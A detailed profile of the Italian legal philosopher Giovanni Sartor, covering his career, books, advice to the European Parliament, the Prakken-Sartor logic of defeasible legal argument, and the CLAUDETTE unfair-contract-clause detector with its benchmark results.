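# Giovanni Sartor: career and work in artificial intelligence and law

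## Career, posts and books

Giovanni Sartor (born in 1959 in Castelfranco Veneto) is an Italian legal philosopher who has worked on artificial intelligence and law since the 1980s. He is a professor at the University of Bologna and, part-time, at the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate and research institution in Florence. With the Dutch researcher Henry Prakken, he developed a logic of legal argument. He has also helped develop software that looks for unlawful terms in contracts and privacy policies, and he has written for more than twenty years on who should be responsible for what an AI system does. He has also written textbooks, for which lawyers in Italy may know him better.

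Legal informatics is the study of computing as applied to law, and often also of the law that governs computing, such as data protection or the protection of software. AI and law is a narrower field, whose researchers model legal reasoning by computer and build AI tools for legal tasks, such as applying a tax rule, finding a relevant precedent or forecasting a judgment. Sartor has worked in both fields, and he thinks a lawyer needs both, because nobody can say whether a profiling system breaks the law without some idea of how the system works.

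The older kind of legal AI runs on rules that people write. In *L'intelligenza artificiale e il diritto* ("Artificial intelligence and law"), Sartor (2022) uses the example of a scholarship for EU citizens under 30 who have taken at least four exams with an average above 28. An expert writes each condition as an if-then rule. Sofia is 25 and Romanian, and has taken five exams with an average of 29. From these facts the program derives that she is an EU citizen, then that she meets the personal and academic conditions, and finally that she has a right to the scholarship. The program doesn't understand what an exam is, but a reader can check every step. However, someone has to write down in advance everything the program may need, including common sense, so rule-based systems have succeeded only in narrow areas such as tax and social security. A machine-learning system instead finds statistical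 patterns in examples, such as a few thousand past cases with their outcomes, and applies them to new cases. This works for problems no expert could reduce to rules, but people may not be able to follow how the system reaches its answer. They still can with a decision tree, but not with a deep neural network.

### From Bologna to Bologna

Sartor took his law degree at Bologna in 1983 and his doctorate at the EUI in 1987. His thesis dealt with knowledge representation in legal applications of AI, or how to write law down so that a program can reason with it. It earned a special mention for "exceptional scientific value", according to the curriculum vitae on the University of Bologna's *Giovanni Sartor* page. In the 2022 book he thanks the legal philosopher Enrico Pattaro for backing him when the subject was still largely unexplored.

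Sartor was an official at the Court of Justice of the European Communities in Luxembourg from 1987 to 1989, and a researcher at the legal documentation institute of Italy's National Research Council from 1990 to 1996. He also taught computer law part-time at Modena from 1988 to 1997, and has been a lawyer since 1990. In 1996 he became professor of jurisprudence at Queen's University Belfast.

He held the Belfast chair until 1999, coordinated the law school's doctoral programme in 1999–2000, and was an honorary professor there from 2003 to 2006. In October 2026 the *Giovanni Sartor* page of the EUI's Centre for Digital Society still described him as "now" honorary professor in Belfast, although his CV lists that post as ending in 2006.

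By 2000 he was back in Bologna, running a doctoral programme in computers and law and a master's in legal informatics. He holds a chair there in philosophy of law and legal informatics. He works at CIRSFID, the university's research centre for legal history, philosophy, sociology and informatics, which now has links to Bologna's AI institute, Alma AI. According to his page at Católica Law School in Lisbon, he coordinates Alma AI's unit on AI for law and governance.

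The EUI appointed him in 2006 to a Marie Curie chair, an EU-funded post, with a project on putting European laws into "executable format" so that software could process them. Two smaller EUI projects, on tools for people who draft legislation, followed in 2007 and 2008. His projects then turned to automated systems. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, funded work on liability for such systems between 2010 and 2016, and he co-led a project on rules for autonomous weapons in 2013–2014. His largest award came later, an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU body that funds frontier research, for CompuLaw, a project on computable law.

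### Offices and present roles

He has also helped run the field's institutions for three decades. He joined the executive committee of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law in 1995 and was the association's president from 2009 to 2011. He became co-director of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 1995 and co-editor of *Ratio Juris*, a general journal of jurisprudence, in 2007. From 2007 to 2011 he coordinated a summer school on Legislative XML, a way of marking up statutes so that a computer can recognise their articles and clauses. A school on law and logic at the EUI replaced it in 2012. Stanford Law School's *Giovanni Sartor* page, written for a conference in 2023, also lists a third school, on AI and law, and visiting posts at Bocconi in Milan, Católica in Lisbon and Surrey.

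At that conference, Stanford's centre for legal informatics gave its annual CodeX Prize to Sartor, Prakken and the British computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon for their work on legal argumentation. Stanford Law School's *Third Annual Codex Prize Honors Pioneering Researchers in 'Legal Argumentation Theory'* (2023) quotes Bench-Capon as saying the three had been sharing ideas since 1991.

As of December 2026, Sartor's main post is still at the University of Bologna, but sources describe it differently. The university listed him as a full professor in May 2026, and the author note to an article by Galli, Lagioia and Sartor describes him as a full professor at Bologna and a part-time professor at the European University Institute (EUI). The EUI's *Giovanni Sartor* page lists him as part-time at both. These descriptions may not conflict, since "full professor" is a rank and "part-time" describes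 hours.

The EUI's profile of Sartor lists his contract there as running "until 2026", without giving a month. In October 2026 the Centre for a Digital Society still listed him as a part-time professor and an adviser to the centre. It is unclear whether he will stay into 2027.

He also sits on the Scientific Council of the European Research Council (ERC), a body of 22 scholars that sets the ERC's funding strategy and selects the people who evaluate proposals. The European Commission appointed him for four years from 2 March 2022 (European Commission, *Commission appoints top scientists*, 2022). It has since renewed his term for two more years, according to the ERC's *Six new members of the ERC Scientific Council* (2025), which dates that round of changes from 1 January 2026. A repost of the Commission's own notice gives the renewal as one year, but the ERC is more likely to be right about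 its own council. If it is, his term runs until around the beginning of 2028.

### Books

His main books up to 2021, in order of date, are these:

- *Artificial Intelligence in Law* (1993)
- *Logical Models of Legal Argumentation* (1996)
- *Judicial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (1998)
- *The Law of Electronic Agents* (2003)
- *Il codice in materia di protezione dei dati personali* (2003), on Italy's data protection code
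- *Legal Reasoning: A Cognitive Approach to the Law* (2005)
- *Corso di informatica giuridica* (2010), a course in legal informatics
- *Leibniz: Puzzles in the Law* (2013)
- *Statutory Interpretation: Pragmatics and Argumentation* (2021), with Douglas Walton and Fabrizio Macagno

Three books in Italian have followed. The first, *L'intelligenza artificiale e il diritto*, is a short, open-access introduction for lawyers without technical training. Sartor begins with three revolutions: personal computers in the 1980s, the internet in the 1990s, and now AI. The first two each brought lawyers new problems as well as new tools. He describes lawyers' mixture of hope and alarm about AI with *deinós*, a word from the chorus of Sophocles' *Antigone* that can mean both wonderful and terrible.

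Sartor lists speech recognition, translation and automated decisions among AI's promising uses, along with tools that make lawyers better informed. His chapter on risks covers algorithmic discrimination, profiling, political manipulation and state surveillance, with China's social credit system as one of the cases. He concludes that AI will not develop with respect for individual needs and social values without effective legal rules, though he adds that rules alone will not be enough and the technology must also develop in the right direction. He also argues that law needs AI, because people cannot police online markets or check algorithms for fairness at the necessary scale without it.

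Sartor wrote in the book in 2022 that artificial systems show intelligence only in the specific fields they were designed for. General-purpose language models have since made this claim outdated.

His treatment of "predictive justice", the forecasting of court decisions by machine, has held up better. He starts by asking what such a system has learned from. Researchers have forecast the votes of US Supreme Court justices from the subject of a case, its procedural history and the justices' politics and careers, without considering the legal arguments. Such forecasts may be very useful to a party deciding whether to settle, but they are much less useful to a judge, who has to decide the merits. In another of his examples, supervised release, one system might learn from past rulings to forecast what the average judge would do, while another might learn from what defendants did after release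 to estimate the chance of a new offence. Both could be marketed under the same name, but only the second gives the judge information about the defendant.

For most lawsuits there is no such outside fact to check against, only what judges have decided before. Sartor gives an example in which half of all judges award €1,000 in a certain kind of case, a quarter award €500 and a quarter €1,500. A system forecasts €1,000, and every judge starts to follow it. If the right figure is €800, each award is now wrong by €200, where the average error used to be €350, and like cases are treated alike. Moving every award to the average can never increase the average error, but it doesn't reduce it if all the judges err in the same direction, as they would if they shared a prejudice. Sartor accepts that such a system would reproduce the faults of the prevailing decisions along with their merits. He also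 points out that the law already uses precedent to make decisions more consistent, and that open disagreement among judges can lead to better answers.

Sartor opposes giving machine judgments binding force, even in trivial disputes. One of his reasons is that present systems have no awareness of the facts they rule on or of why those facts matter to anyone, though he acknowledges that this objection depends on the state of the technology. His stronger reason is that a judge who receives an answer without reasons cannot assess it and may drift into obeying it. He would therefore refuse an unexplained "oracle" even as an adviser. A system that gave reasons could be helpful. The judge might consult it first for a suggestion, or form a view before consulting it and treat any disagreement as a warning. Some Italian jurists have compared this role to that of the Advocate General at the EU's Court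 of Justice, who gives the judges an authoritative but non-binding opinion. In 2022 Sartor knew of no system that met his conditions, though he was hopeful.

He returned to public decisions in *Decidere con l'IA* ("Deciding with AI"), a book with the jurist Amedeo Santosuosso (Santosuosso and Sartor, 2024). According to the publisher's description, the book argues that AI will change our idea of what it is to be fully human, because many mental tasks will no longer belong to people alone, and that we will both govern intelligent machines and be influenced by them. *The History and Development of AI in Courts* (Contissa, Galli and Sartor, 2026), a chapter for an English-language handbook, covers the history of similar topics, from hand-made models of judicial reasoning through machine learning to large language models.

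The newest textbook is *Intelligenza artificiale per giuristi* (2026), "Artificial intelligence for jurists", subtitled "from expert systems to generative AI". It seems to have developed from the 2022 book. The Italian jurist Giovanni Pascuzzi, who presented it in a talk, remarks that the book has grown from one edition to the next, and the lines he quotes from its introduction match the 2022 preface almost word for word. Sartor still argues there that only a lawyer who understands the technology with some precision can help to regulate it.

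Pascuzzi (2026) agrees with that in *Tempo del cambiamento e "intelligenze artificiali" in campo giuridico*. He learns from the book that one should speak of artificial intelligences in the plural, since a 1980s expert system and a modern chatbot carry different risks and call for different rules. But he is more sceptical about predicting court decisions than Sartor was in 2022. He distinguishes outlining a court's general tendencies from predicting a single judgment with certainty, which would require algorithms able to master uncertainty. He thinks we do not have such algorithms, and concludes that prediction in law is seldom possible and sometimes not even desirable.

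Pascuzzi and Sartor disagree less than it seems, though they differ in mood. Pascuzzi rejects certainty, which Sartor never promised, since he describes the kind of forecast a lawyer gives a client every day. Pascuzzi also discusses education, which is not one of Sartor's themes. He criticises an Italian draft decree for making schools and universities teach AI without addressing who there knows enough to teach it. He thinks "training the trainers" is first a job for the universities.

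### Advice to the European Parliament

Sartor has written several studies for the European Parliament on how EU law should deal with these technologies, including one on data protection in 2020 and one on targeted advertising in 2021. Both give their authors' views, not Parliament's. The 2020 study came from Parliament's panel on the future of science and technology, after a proposal by the Greek member Eva Kaili (Kritikos, 2020). The panel wanted to know how AI fits with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which does not mention AI.

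Sartor (2020), in *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*, written with Francesca Lagioia, found that the GDPR and machine learning are compatible if the law is read flexibly. The GDPR says organisations should collect personal data for a stated purpose and no more of it than they need, while machine learning uses huge collections, often gathered before anyone knows how they will be useful. However, an organisation may reuse data for a new purpose if that purpose is not incompatible with the original one. It can also sometimes satisfy the limit on collection by making data harder to trace to a person, for instance by replacing names with codes, instead of collecting less. Sartor and Lagioia wanted stricter treatment for using a system to assess a person than for using that person's data to teach the system general patterns. They argued that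 when a company infers something new about an individual, it creates new personal data, and the usual rules should apply to it.

They criticised the GDPR as vague because it leaves organisations to strike difficult balances on their own, under threat of heavy fines, which may deter small companies from trying anything new. They recommended no major change to the text, but asked data protection authorities for detailed guidance. They also proposed that companies which profile people should have a duty to be reasonable and to explain individual decisions as far as technology and cost allow. Much depends on the guidance, because authorities and courts may not adopt a sensible reading of the law even if the text allows one.

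A year later the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs asked how to ensure that internet users give informed consent to targeted advertising. Sartor, Lagioia and Galli (2021) were much harsher in *Regulating targeted and behavioural advertising in digital services*, writing that the hope that individual choice would protect people "has not passed the test of reality". The GDPR already requires consent to be free, specific and informed, but they found that in practice businesses can get most users to agree to almost anything, because people face endless requests, lack the time and skill to judge them, and want to get on to the page. More disclosure does not help much, since reading it takes more effort than it is worth to any one user.

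So they recommended both making consent fairer and no longer accepting it where it does most harm. To make it fairer, they proposed privacy-friendly default settings, standard menus, clear statements of risk, and bodies that could manage consent for many users collectively. They also set out a range of possible limits on consent, starting with political advertising. Stricter options would ban "take it or leave it" offers, first for essential services and then for all, and the strictest would ban any trade of personal data for services. Where such trades stay legal, they wanted the law to treat the data as payment, so that users get the full protection of contract and consumer law.

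## A logic of legal argument, built with Henry Prakken

A rule-based program like the one that gave Sofia her scholarship uses deduction. If its facts and rules are true, its conclusion must be true, and no further fact can change that. Legal reasoning is usually defeasible, meaning that its conclusions hold unless a better counterargument appears. For example, we can conclude that someone who killed another person intentionally is guilty of murder. If it turns out that the killer acted in self-defence, that conclusion no longer holds, even though the original facts are still true.

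Some researchers tried to keep deduction by writing every exception into the rule, so that the murder rule would cover only intentional killings without self-defence. In *Argumentation in AI and law* (2025), a handbook chapter, Sartor explains that each new exception then requires someone to rewrite every rule it affects, and that the rules become less like the language of the law. This approach also doesn't help when lawyers disagree about which of two rules prevails. In classical logic a contradiction makes every statement provable, so someone has to settle all such conflicts before the program runs.

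Lawyers have a more practical reason to distrust deduction. As Bench-Capon, Prakken and Sartor point out in *Argumentation in legal reasoning*, a client brings a lawyer a story. For example, a man who has developed an innovative product at one company wants to know whether he can accept another company's offer of a job developing something similar. Someone must turn this story into precise facts and rules before deduction can begin.

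### Rules, attacks and defeat

Prakken and Sartor chose to allow conflicts between rules in their system. They presented it to lawyers and AI researchers in *A Dialectical Model of Assessing Conflicting Arguments in Legal Reasoning* (1996), and to logicians in *Argument-based extended logic programming with defeasible priorities* (1997). A user writes the law and the facts of a case as rules. Each rule has a name, a list of conditions and a conclusion, and a fact is a rule with no conditions. Strict rules allow no exceptions, but most legal rules are defeasible, meaning they can have exceptions.

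The system has two kinds of negation. Explicit negation states that something is false, which someone has to show. Weak negation states only that nobody has shown it to be true, so it holds as an assumption until there is an argument to the contrary. In *Formalizing Practical Argumentation Lecture 2*, Prakken (1998) gives the example of a sale that is valid on the assumption that the buyer is not a minor. With weak negation, the seller doesn't have to prove the buyer's age unless someone raises the point. Weak negation works roughly like "unless" in a statute.

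An argument is a chain of rules. Every condition in the chain must be the conclusion of an earlier rule, except the weakly negated conditions, which the argument assumes. New information can create arguments but never removes existing ones. A conclusion no longer holds when a new argument defeats the one supporting it.

There are two forms of attack:

- **Rebutting** means arguing for the opposite conclusion. In a standard example, Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican.
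- **Undercutting** means proving something that the other argument assumed to be absent. An argument that the buyer is a minor undercuts the argument that the sale is valid.

An attack counts as a defeat unless the attacked argument outweighs it. Undercutting always defeats the attacked argument. Rebutting does so unless the rule that produces the attacked argument's conclusion outranks the rule that produces the opposite conclusion. If neither rule outranks the other, the two arguments defeat each other. If one does, its argument *strictly* defeats the other, meaning that it defeats the other and is not defeated by it.

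The system still needs a way to decide which arguments to accept. In *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation*, Prakken recalls that he and Sartor rebuilt their system on a 1995 theory by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, in which acceptance depends only on which arguments defeat which, not on their content. In the first round, the system accepts every argument that nothing defeats. In each later round, it accepts an argument if the arguments it has already accepted strictly defeat everything that defeats it. When a round adds nothing new, the accepted arguments are *justified*. Any argument that a justified argument defeats is *overruled*, and the rest are *defensible*. Both Nixon arguments are defensible because the system does not choose between tied arguments.

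### Altering a protected building

Prakken illustrated the system in his 1998 lectures with a villa that is protected and also needs restructuring. In plain words, there are four rules:

- **r1:** If a building is protected, nobody may modify it.
- **r2:** If a building needs restructuring, its owner may modify it.
- **r3:** A rule that protects artistic buildings prevails over a town-planning rule.
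- **r4:** A later rule prevails over an earlier one.

The last two are rules about other rules. They are the system's most distinctive feature, because users do not have to fix a ranking of rules in advance. Users can argue for a ranking as they would for any other conclusion, and others can attack their arguments. Here r1 protects artistic buildings, and r2 is a later town-planning rule. r1 and r2 conflict over the villa, and r3 and r4 conflict over which of them prevails. Prakken adds a further premise, that r3 outranks r4.

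In the first round, the system accepts the facts and this last premise, since nothing attacks them. The argument from r3 now strictly defeats the argument from r4, so in the second round the system accepts that r1 outranks r2. In the third round it accepts the argument from r1. The fourth round adds nothing, so the verdict is that nobody may modify the villa.

The same verdict can come from a dialogue between a proponent and an opponent, which is closer to how lawyers work. The proponent starts with an argument. The opponent must reply with an argument that defeats it, and a tie is enough. The proponent then has the harder task of strictly defeating that reply, or arguing for a priority that allows the previous argument to do so. The proponent may not repeat a move. A player who cannot move loses, and an argument is justified if the proponent can win whatever the opponent does.

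In *Formalizing Practical Argumentation Lecture 3*, Prakken applies this dialogue to the building example in five moves. The proponent argues from r1 that nobody may modify the building, and the opponent replies from r2 that the owner may, because it needs restructuring. The proponent then uses r3 to argue that the protection rule prevails, and the opponent uses r4 to argue that the later rule does. The proponent answers that r3 prevails over r4 because it is more specific. The opponent has no reply, so the proponent wins.

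Prakken reports that any argument that can be proved in the dialogue would also be accepted in the rounds. If each argument has only a finite number of defeaters, any argument accepted in the rounds can also be proved in the dialogue.

Without the final move, r3 and r4 tie, so neither r1 nor r2 outranks the other, and both arguments about the building are merely defensible. If r4 outranked r3, the owner would win. People have to supply any preference for old buildings over new planning rules, and the system then works out its consequences.

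### Precedents, values and burdens of proof

Courts also reason from earlier cases. In the 1980s, an American program called HYPO compared trade-secret cases by their *factors*, the features that favour one side or the other. Prakken and Sartor brought this approach into their own system in a 1998 paper. They represented each factor, or group of factors, as a defeasible rule, and each decision as a ranking of those rules.

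In an invented case, a company kept a formula locked away, which counts in its favour, but also showed it to a supplier, which counts against it. The company won, so the precedent gives the rule based on secrecy priority over the rule based on disclosure. In a new dispute with the same two factors, the company can cite this precedent. But if a competitor could also have worked out the formula from the finished product, the defendant can distinguish the precedent, because the earlier court did not weigh secrecy against disclosure and this new factor together. Citing and distinguishing are both moves in the dialogue, and each can introduce new premises.

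In 2003, Trevor Bench-Capon and Sartor asked why one set of factors should outweigh another. They answered that each factor serves a value, and that lawyers explain past decisions with theories about which values matter more. Sartor describes this as shifting the focus from single arguments to whole theories.

They used old cases about the capture of wild animals. In *Keeble v Hickeringill*, the defendant frightened ducks away from a pond where the plaintiff caught them for a living. The plaintiff won, although he did not yet have the ducks. In *Young v Hitchens*, the plaintiff had almost closed his net around a shoal when the defendant went in and took the fish, and the plaintiff lost. The plaintiff's lack of possession favours the defendant in both cases, because a clear rule about possession makes the law more certain and so reduces litigation. Earning a living favours whoever does it,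 because the law protects productive work. From *Keeble*, one can infer that productive work outweighs certainty. In *Young*, both men were working for a living, so the defendant had productive work and certainty on his side, while the plaintiff had only productive work. A single ranking of values therefore explains both results. Each party can build such a theory, and the better one explains more cases with fewer arbitrary assumptions. With only a few cases, more than one theory may fit.

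Prakken and Sartor also worked on burdens of proof, because the basic system, unlike courts, treats all ties alike. Suppose a claim depends on the absence of an exception, and the evidence about the exception is evenly balanced. The argument for the exception undercuts the claim, and nothing strictly defeats that argument, so the claim is not justified. This is the right result in a criminal trial where the prosecution must remove any reasonable doubt about self-defence, but not in a civil case where the defendant has to prove the exception.

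They therefore analysed the burden of persuasion separately from the burden of production, which is the duty to bring enough evidence to raise an issue. The burden of persuasion matters at the end of a case, when no more evidence can come in. The party that bears it must then have a justified argument, not merely a defensible one. They also proposed making the standard of proof part of the definition of defeat. A slightly stronger argument might then defeat its rival in a civil case, while an argument for criminal guilt would need to be much stronger.

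Sartor's 2025 chapter treats some ties between arguments differently from the 1990s system. In his example, the police know that a driver, Lisa, was travelling at either 80 or 90 km/h, but not which. She is liable to the same fine at either speed. Under the earlier system, neither argument about her speed is justified, so the fine is not justified either. In the new version, Sartor considers every consistent way of labelling the arguments as accepted or rejected, and treats a conclusion as justified if each labelling accepts some argument for it. Lisa therefore has to pay. This is closer to common sense, but when three arguments attack one another in a circle, there is no consistent way to label them all. Prakken had discussed this problem in 1998, and his solution was to leave such arguments unlabelled.

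The two still work together. *Modelling cause-in-fact in legal cases through defeasible argumentation* (Pisano et al., 2025), which both co-wrote, applies the method to causation. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. That test fails when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, since neither fire was necessary. The new model instead identifies causes through the arguments that help make a conclusion justified, so it can count both fires as causes.

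### Reasoning and interpretation

Sartor set out the philosophy behind this work in *Legal Reasoning* (2005). He argues that lawyers use the same mental abilities as anyone else who has to decide what to believe and what to do. People have limited time and information, so they have to act on provisional conclusions and revise them later. Sartor therefore sees defeasibility as part of being rational, not as a defect in legal thinking. In the 2025 chapter he contrasts a set of axioms, which must be consistent, with an "argumentation basis", which contains reasons that can conflict and reasons for preferring some of them to others.

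*Statutory Interpretation* (2021), written with the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and the philosopher of language Fabrizio Macagno, applies this view to the meaning of legal texts. It treats the traditional canons of interpretation as patterns of defeasible argument. One canon is that a reading which fits ordinary language is normally the right one, and another favours the reading that best serves the law's purpose.

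Lisa's case shows how such an argument can decide a dispute. Suppose she drove at 80 km/h where the limit is 50 and claims necessity, an exception that outranks the rule imposing the fine. Her emergency was a business meeting, and the other side argues that the exception does not cover business meetings because excluding them better serves the values behind the law. That argument undercuts Lisa's by making the necessity rule inapplicable, so the fine stands. She could reply with a different canon, and the parties would then have to argue about which canon prevails. The model can show what they disagree about, but not how to rank the canons.

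### Who writes the rules?

The main objection to this approach is that someone must first turn legal texts into rules. Sartor accepts that the research has not yet led to applications with a major impact on legal practice, and he mainly blames this "knowledge representation bottleneck". Writing the rules is expensive, and the results are often idiosyncratic or doubtful. Large language models strengthen the objection because they can work directly on statutes, judgments and a client's account. A lawyer who can ask a chatbot about the villa may see little reason to write out r1 to r4.

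Sartor suggests that language models could do the translation by extracting rules and arguments from court opinions and putting them into formal language. The logic would then derive the conclusions in steps that people can check. Users could also question the system in ordinary language. He presents this as an opportunity, and the chapter reports no experiment that tests it.

I̶t is a reasonable answer, but it moves the difficulty instead of removing it.

 

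Sartor distinguishes a valid inference, in which the conclusion follows from the premises, from a sound one, in which the premises are also acceptable. If a language model misses an exception in a statute, the logic will validly derive the wrong verdict, so a lawyer would still have to check the rules.

Sartor also suggests using arguments to explain the results of machine-learning systems. Confalonieri (2025) reviews research on this idea and lists a 2023 paper by Antonino Rotolo and Sartor as a systematic account of the subject. However, an argument may give good reasons for a result without showing how the system reached it.

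The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), which Sartor co-wrote, proposes a method for this. It treats rights as defeasible rules and the grounds for limiting them as defeaters. For example, public safety might justify facial recognition in a public place if the system is effective, no less intrusive option exists and there are safeguards against bias. New evidence of bias could defeat that justification, and the authority would then have to change the system or stop using it.

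The method has eight steps. Assessors define the system's purpose, list the situations in which people might use it, and describe each one. They identify the legal obligations and the rights involved, decide which rights each use promotes or damages, and rank those rights where necessary. Finally, they reason from all this to a result. For example, a university could use AI to award scholarships with the students' consent, which would promote privacy. It could also do so without consent, using a transparent system based on either income or academic performance. Both options would damage privacy, but using income would promote social assistance, while using academic performance would promote merit.

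The details of the method need more work. In another example, a developer trains a system on patients' data without their consent during a deadly pandemic. Privacy ranks first and public health second, but the system damages privacy, so the method adopts public health instead. That step doesn't include a check on whether the damage was justified, so the assessors must already have settled this when they weighed the rights.

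The paper also compares uses with a formula that gives more weight to higher-ranking rights. With two rights, the first counts for 2 and the second for 1. The pandemic system gains 1 for public health and loses 2 for privacy, so it scores −1, even though the method gave priority to public health. A designer who followed the score would avoid this use whenever an alternative scored higher. Ferrigno and colleagues call such formulas heuristics and leave a complete formal model and the algorithms to future work. People would still have to supply the rankings and judge the effect on each right, so the method does not remove the bottleneck.

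## Software that checks contracts and compliance: CLAUDETTE and the CompuLaw grant

Sartor's logic relies on rules written by people, but he has also worked on software that learns from examples labelled by lawyers. The best-known result of this work is CLAUDETTE, a machine-learning system that flags potentially unfair clauses in online contracts and problems in privacy policies. It predates CompuLaw, Sartor's ERC project on computable law (law in a form that software can process and apply), but later became part of it.

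### The CompuLaw grant

CompuLaw starts from the premise that AI systems are too numerous, fast and autonomous for people to monitor them directly or foresee everything illegal they might do. According to *Legal protection in the era of infosphere*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, the law can therefore keep control only if programmers build legal requirements into the systems themselves. A self-driving car, for example, would apply traffic law as it drove, instead of leaving a court to deal with the consequences.

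The premise that people cannot monitor AI systems unaided is more convincing than the conclusion, because people could also use other software to inspect those systems from outside. CLAUDETTE does something similar with contracts. It reads what a company has published and does not influence how the company's own systems behave.

The ERC announced the award on 28 March 2019, and the project began that November. EUI's *ERC awards Advanced Grant to Giovanni Sartor for 'CompuLaw'* (2019) describes a five-year partnership. Bologna supplied expertise in legal informatics, logic and computing, while the EUI covered law, economics and the theory of regulation, with professors Deirdre Curtin and Hans-W. Micklitz taking part. A five-year project would have ended in October 2024, but some sources give 2025, and CORDIS lists project publications into 2026.

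CompuLaw had three subprojects:

- **Legal issues:** how AI affects people's rights, who is responsible for what a system does, and how to prevent discrimination.
- **Computing methods:** logics for laws and burdens of proof, ways to apply rules in the light of precedents and values, and machine learning.
- **A combined approach:** a single framework that joins the legal and technical work.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* covers the work up to 30 April 2024. For the combined approach, it lists a prototype online tool for legal argumentation, tests of several machine-learning algorithms, and further development of CLAUDETTE. The project had also promised "autonomous legal agents", programs that would follow legal norms, for self-driving vehicles and consumer markets, but these were still only planned in that report. The project's publications include work on Stipula, a programming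 language for legal contracts, which is closer to putting law inside software, but CompuLaw's most thoroughly tested tool checks documents from outside.

### How CLAUDETTE works

Under a 1993 EU directive, a term in a consumer contract is unfair if the parties did not negotiate it individually and, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. Such a term does not bind the consumer. Few consumers go to court, so every member state also lets a body such as a consumer agency or association challenge unfair terms on consumers' behalf.

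These bodies are short of staff. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2019) divides their work into four tasks: choosing the contracts, searching them for suspicious clauses, assessing those clauses legally, and preparing the case. The CLAUDETTE software automates only the search.

The team first labelled examples from the terms of service of 50 online platforms, including Amazon, Facebook, Netflix and Uber. They looked for eight kinds of clause. Some limit the provider's liability or let it change or end the service as it likes. Others require disputes to go to a foreign court or be decided under foreign law, force the consumer into arbitration, let the provider delete the consumer's content, or treat mere use of the site as agreement. The annotators rated each clause they found as 1 (clearly fair), 2 (potentially unfair) or 3 (clearly unfair).

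They based these grades on the directive and on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. A clause that sent consumers to a court in another country got a 3, because the Court had already ruled on such clauses. A clause that bound people simply for using a site got a 2, because there was a good argument that it was unfair but the Court had never ruled on it.

In the second step, the team trained a program on these labels. They treated grades 2 and 3 as one class, "potentially unfair", and everything else as the other. The program looked for words and short phrases that were more common in the first class, such as "sole discretion", "any time" and "reserves the". The third step was to apply the trained program to new contracts. On the team's website, a user could paste in a contract and get it back with the suspicious sentences highlighted and the likely type of unfairness marked.

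Because the program merges the two grades, a highlight does not show whether the courts have already condemned such a clause or whether a lawyer would have to argue that it is unfair. The program also has trouble with context. The annotators gave a 3 to a sentence in Dropbox's terms that sent disputes to courts in San Francisco, and a 1 to the next sentence, which exempted consumers whose own law lets them sue at home, as EU law does. Together, the two sentences do an EU consumer little harm, but a program that takes each sentence separately will still flag the first. Lippi and colleagues acknowledged this problem and were looking for ways to use the context.

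The seven authors did not say who did what, but their posts and earlier work suggest how they divided the work. Micklitz, then in the EUI's law department, had co-written the 2017 study that set out the four tasks. Marco Lippi and Paolo Torroni worked in engineering and computer science departments and had already used machine learning to find claims and arguments in legal texts. Francesca Lagioia, who worked in the EUI's law department and now has posts at Bologna and the EUI, has become one of Sartor's closest collaborators. She co-wrote his studies for the European Parliament, and with Lippi, Torroni and Federico Ruggeri she developed a later version meant to explain why a clause is unfair. By 2024 the group also had members in Kraków and Leiden, according to the list of collaborators in Lippi's *LLMs for Unfairness Detection in Consumer Contracts* (2024).

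### How well it did in 2018

The 50 contracts contained 12,011 sentences, of which 1,032, or 8.6%, were potentially unfair. The share ranged from 3.3% in Microsoft's terms to 16.2% in those of TrueCaller, a caller-identification app. The team dropped fragments of fewer than five words for the experiments, which left 9,414 sentences. They tested the program on each contract after training it on the others.

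Simple accuracy would be a poor measure, because a program that never flagged anything would classify about 89% of the sentences correctly. The team therefore used recall and precision. The best version, which combined the votes of five programs, found 80% of the unfair sentences (its recall), and 83% of the sentences it flagged were actually unfair (its precision).

A third measure, F1, combines the two and is low if either is low. The table compares the best version with some of the others and with two deliberately crude baselines.

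| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five programs voting | 0.828 | 0.798 | 0.806 |
| Eight word-based programs, one for each kind of clause | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.784 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.729 | 0.739 | 0.722 |
| Flagging every sentence | 0.123 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| Flagging at random | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The neural networks did worse than the simpler word-based programs, perhaps because they had only 50 contracts to learn from. The team chose the eight word-based programs for the website because they ran more efficiently than the full vote.

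These scores measure agreement with the team's lawyers, not with courts. They are good enough for a consumer association, which could read about a tenth of the sentences and still see most of the suspicious ones. An individual consumer has more reason to be careful, because a contract may contain an unfair clause even if the software highlights nothing.

It is less clear how much CLAUDETTE helps enforcement. The group later reported that virtually all popular platforms have terms that directly violate EU rules. If so, agencies can easily find terms to challenge, and they mostly lack people to assess the clauses and bring the cases, which is work CLAUDETTE doesn't do.

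### Language models take the same test

Lawyers took a long time to produce CLAUDETTE's labels, which can go out of date as companies change their wording. A large language model might avoid this problem, since it can follow a written definition of unfairness without special training. Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues, including Lagioia, Lippi and Sartor, tested this idea in *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection* (2025).

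By then the collection had grown to 142 contracts and 37,895 sentences, 3,049 of them unfair. It also had a ninth category, for clauses that make the privacy policy part of the contract. The team compared seven language models with the original word-based method and with several versions of BERT, an older, much smaller language model that they trained further on the labelled contracts.

The large models worked best when the team split the task in two. The team first asked whether a sentence was about a category such as arbitration, and only then whether it was unfair. Otherwise the models tended to flag sentences unrelated to any of the categories.

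The best BERT model had an average F1 of 0.78 across the nine categories and the "fair" class. The best large model, Qwen-32B, reached 0.72, and the best of the smaller ones reached 0.62. Panarelli and colleagues concluded that the trained BERT models were still superior. The BERT models were also faster, taking one or two milliseconds per clause compared with at least a second for the large models.

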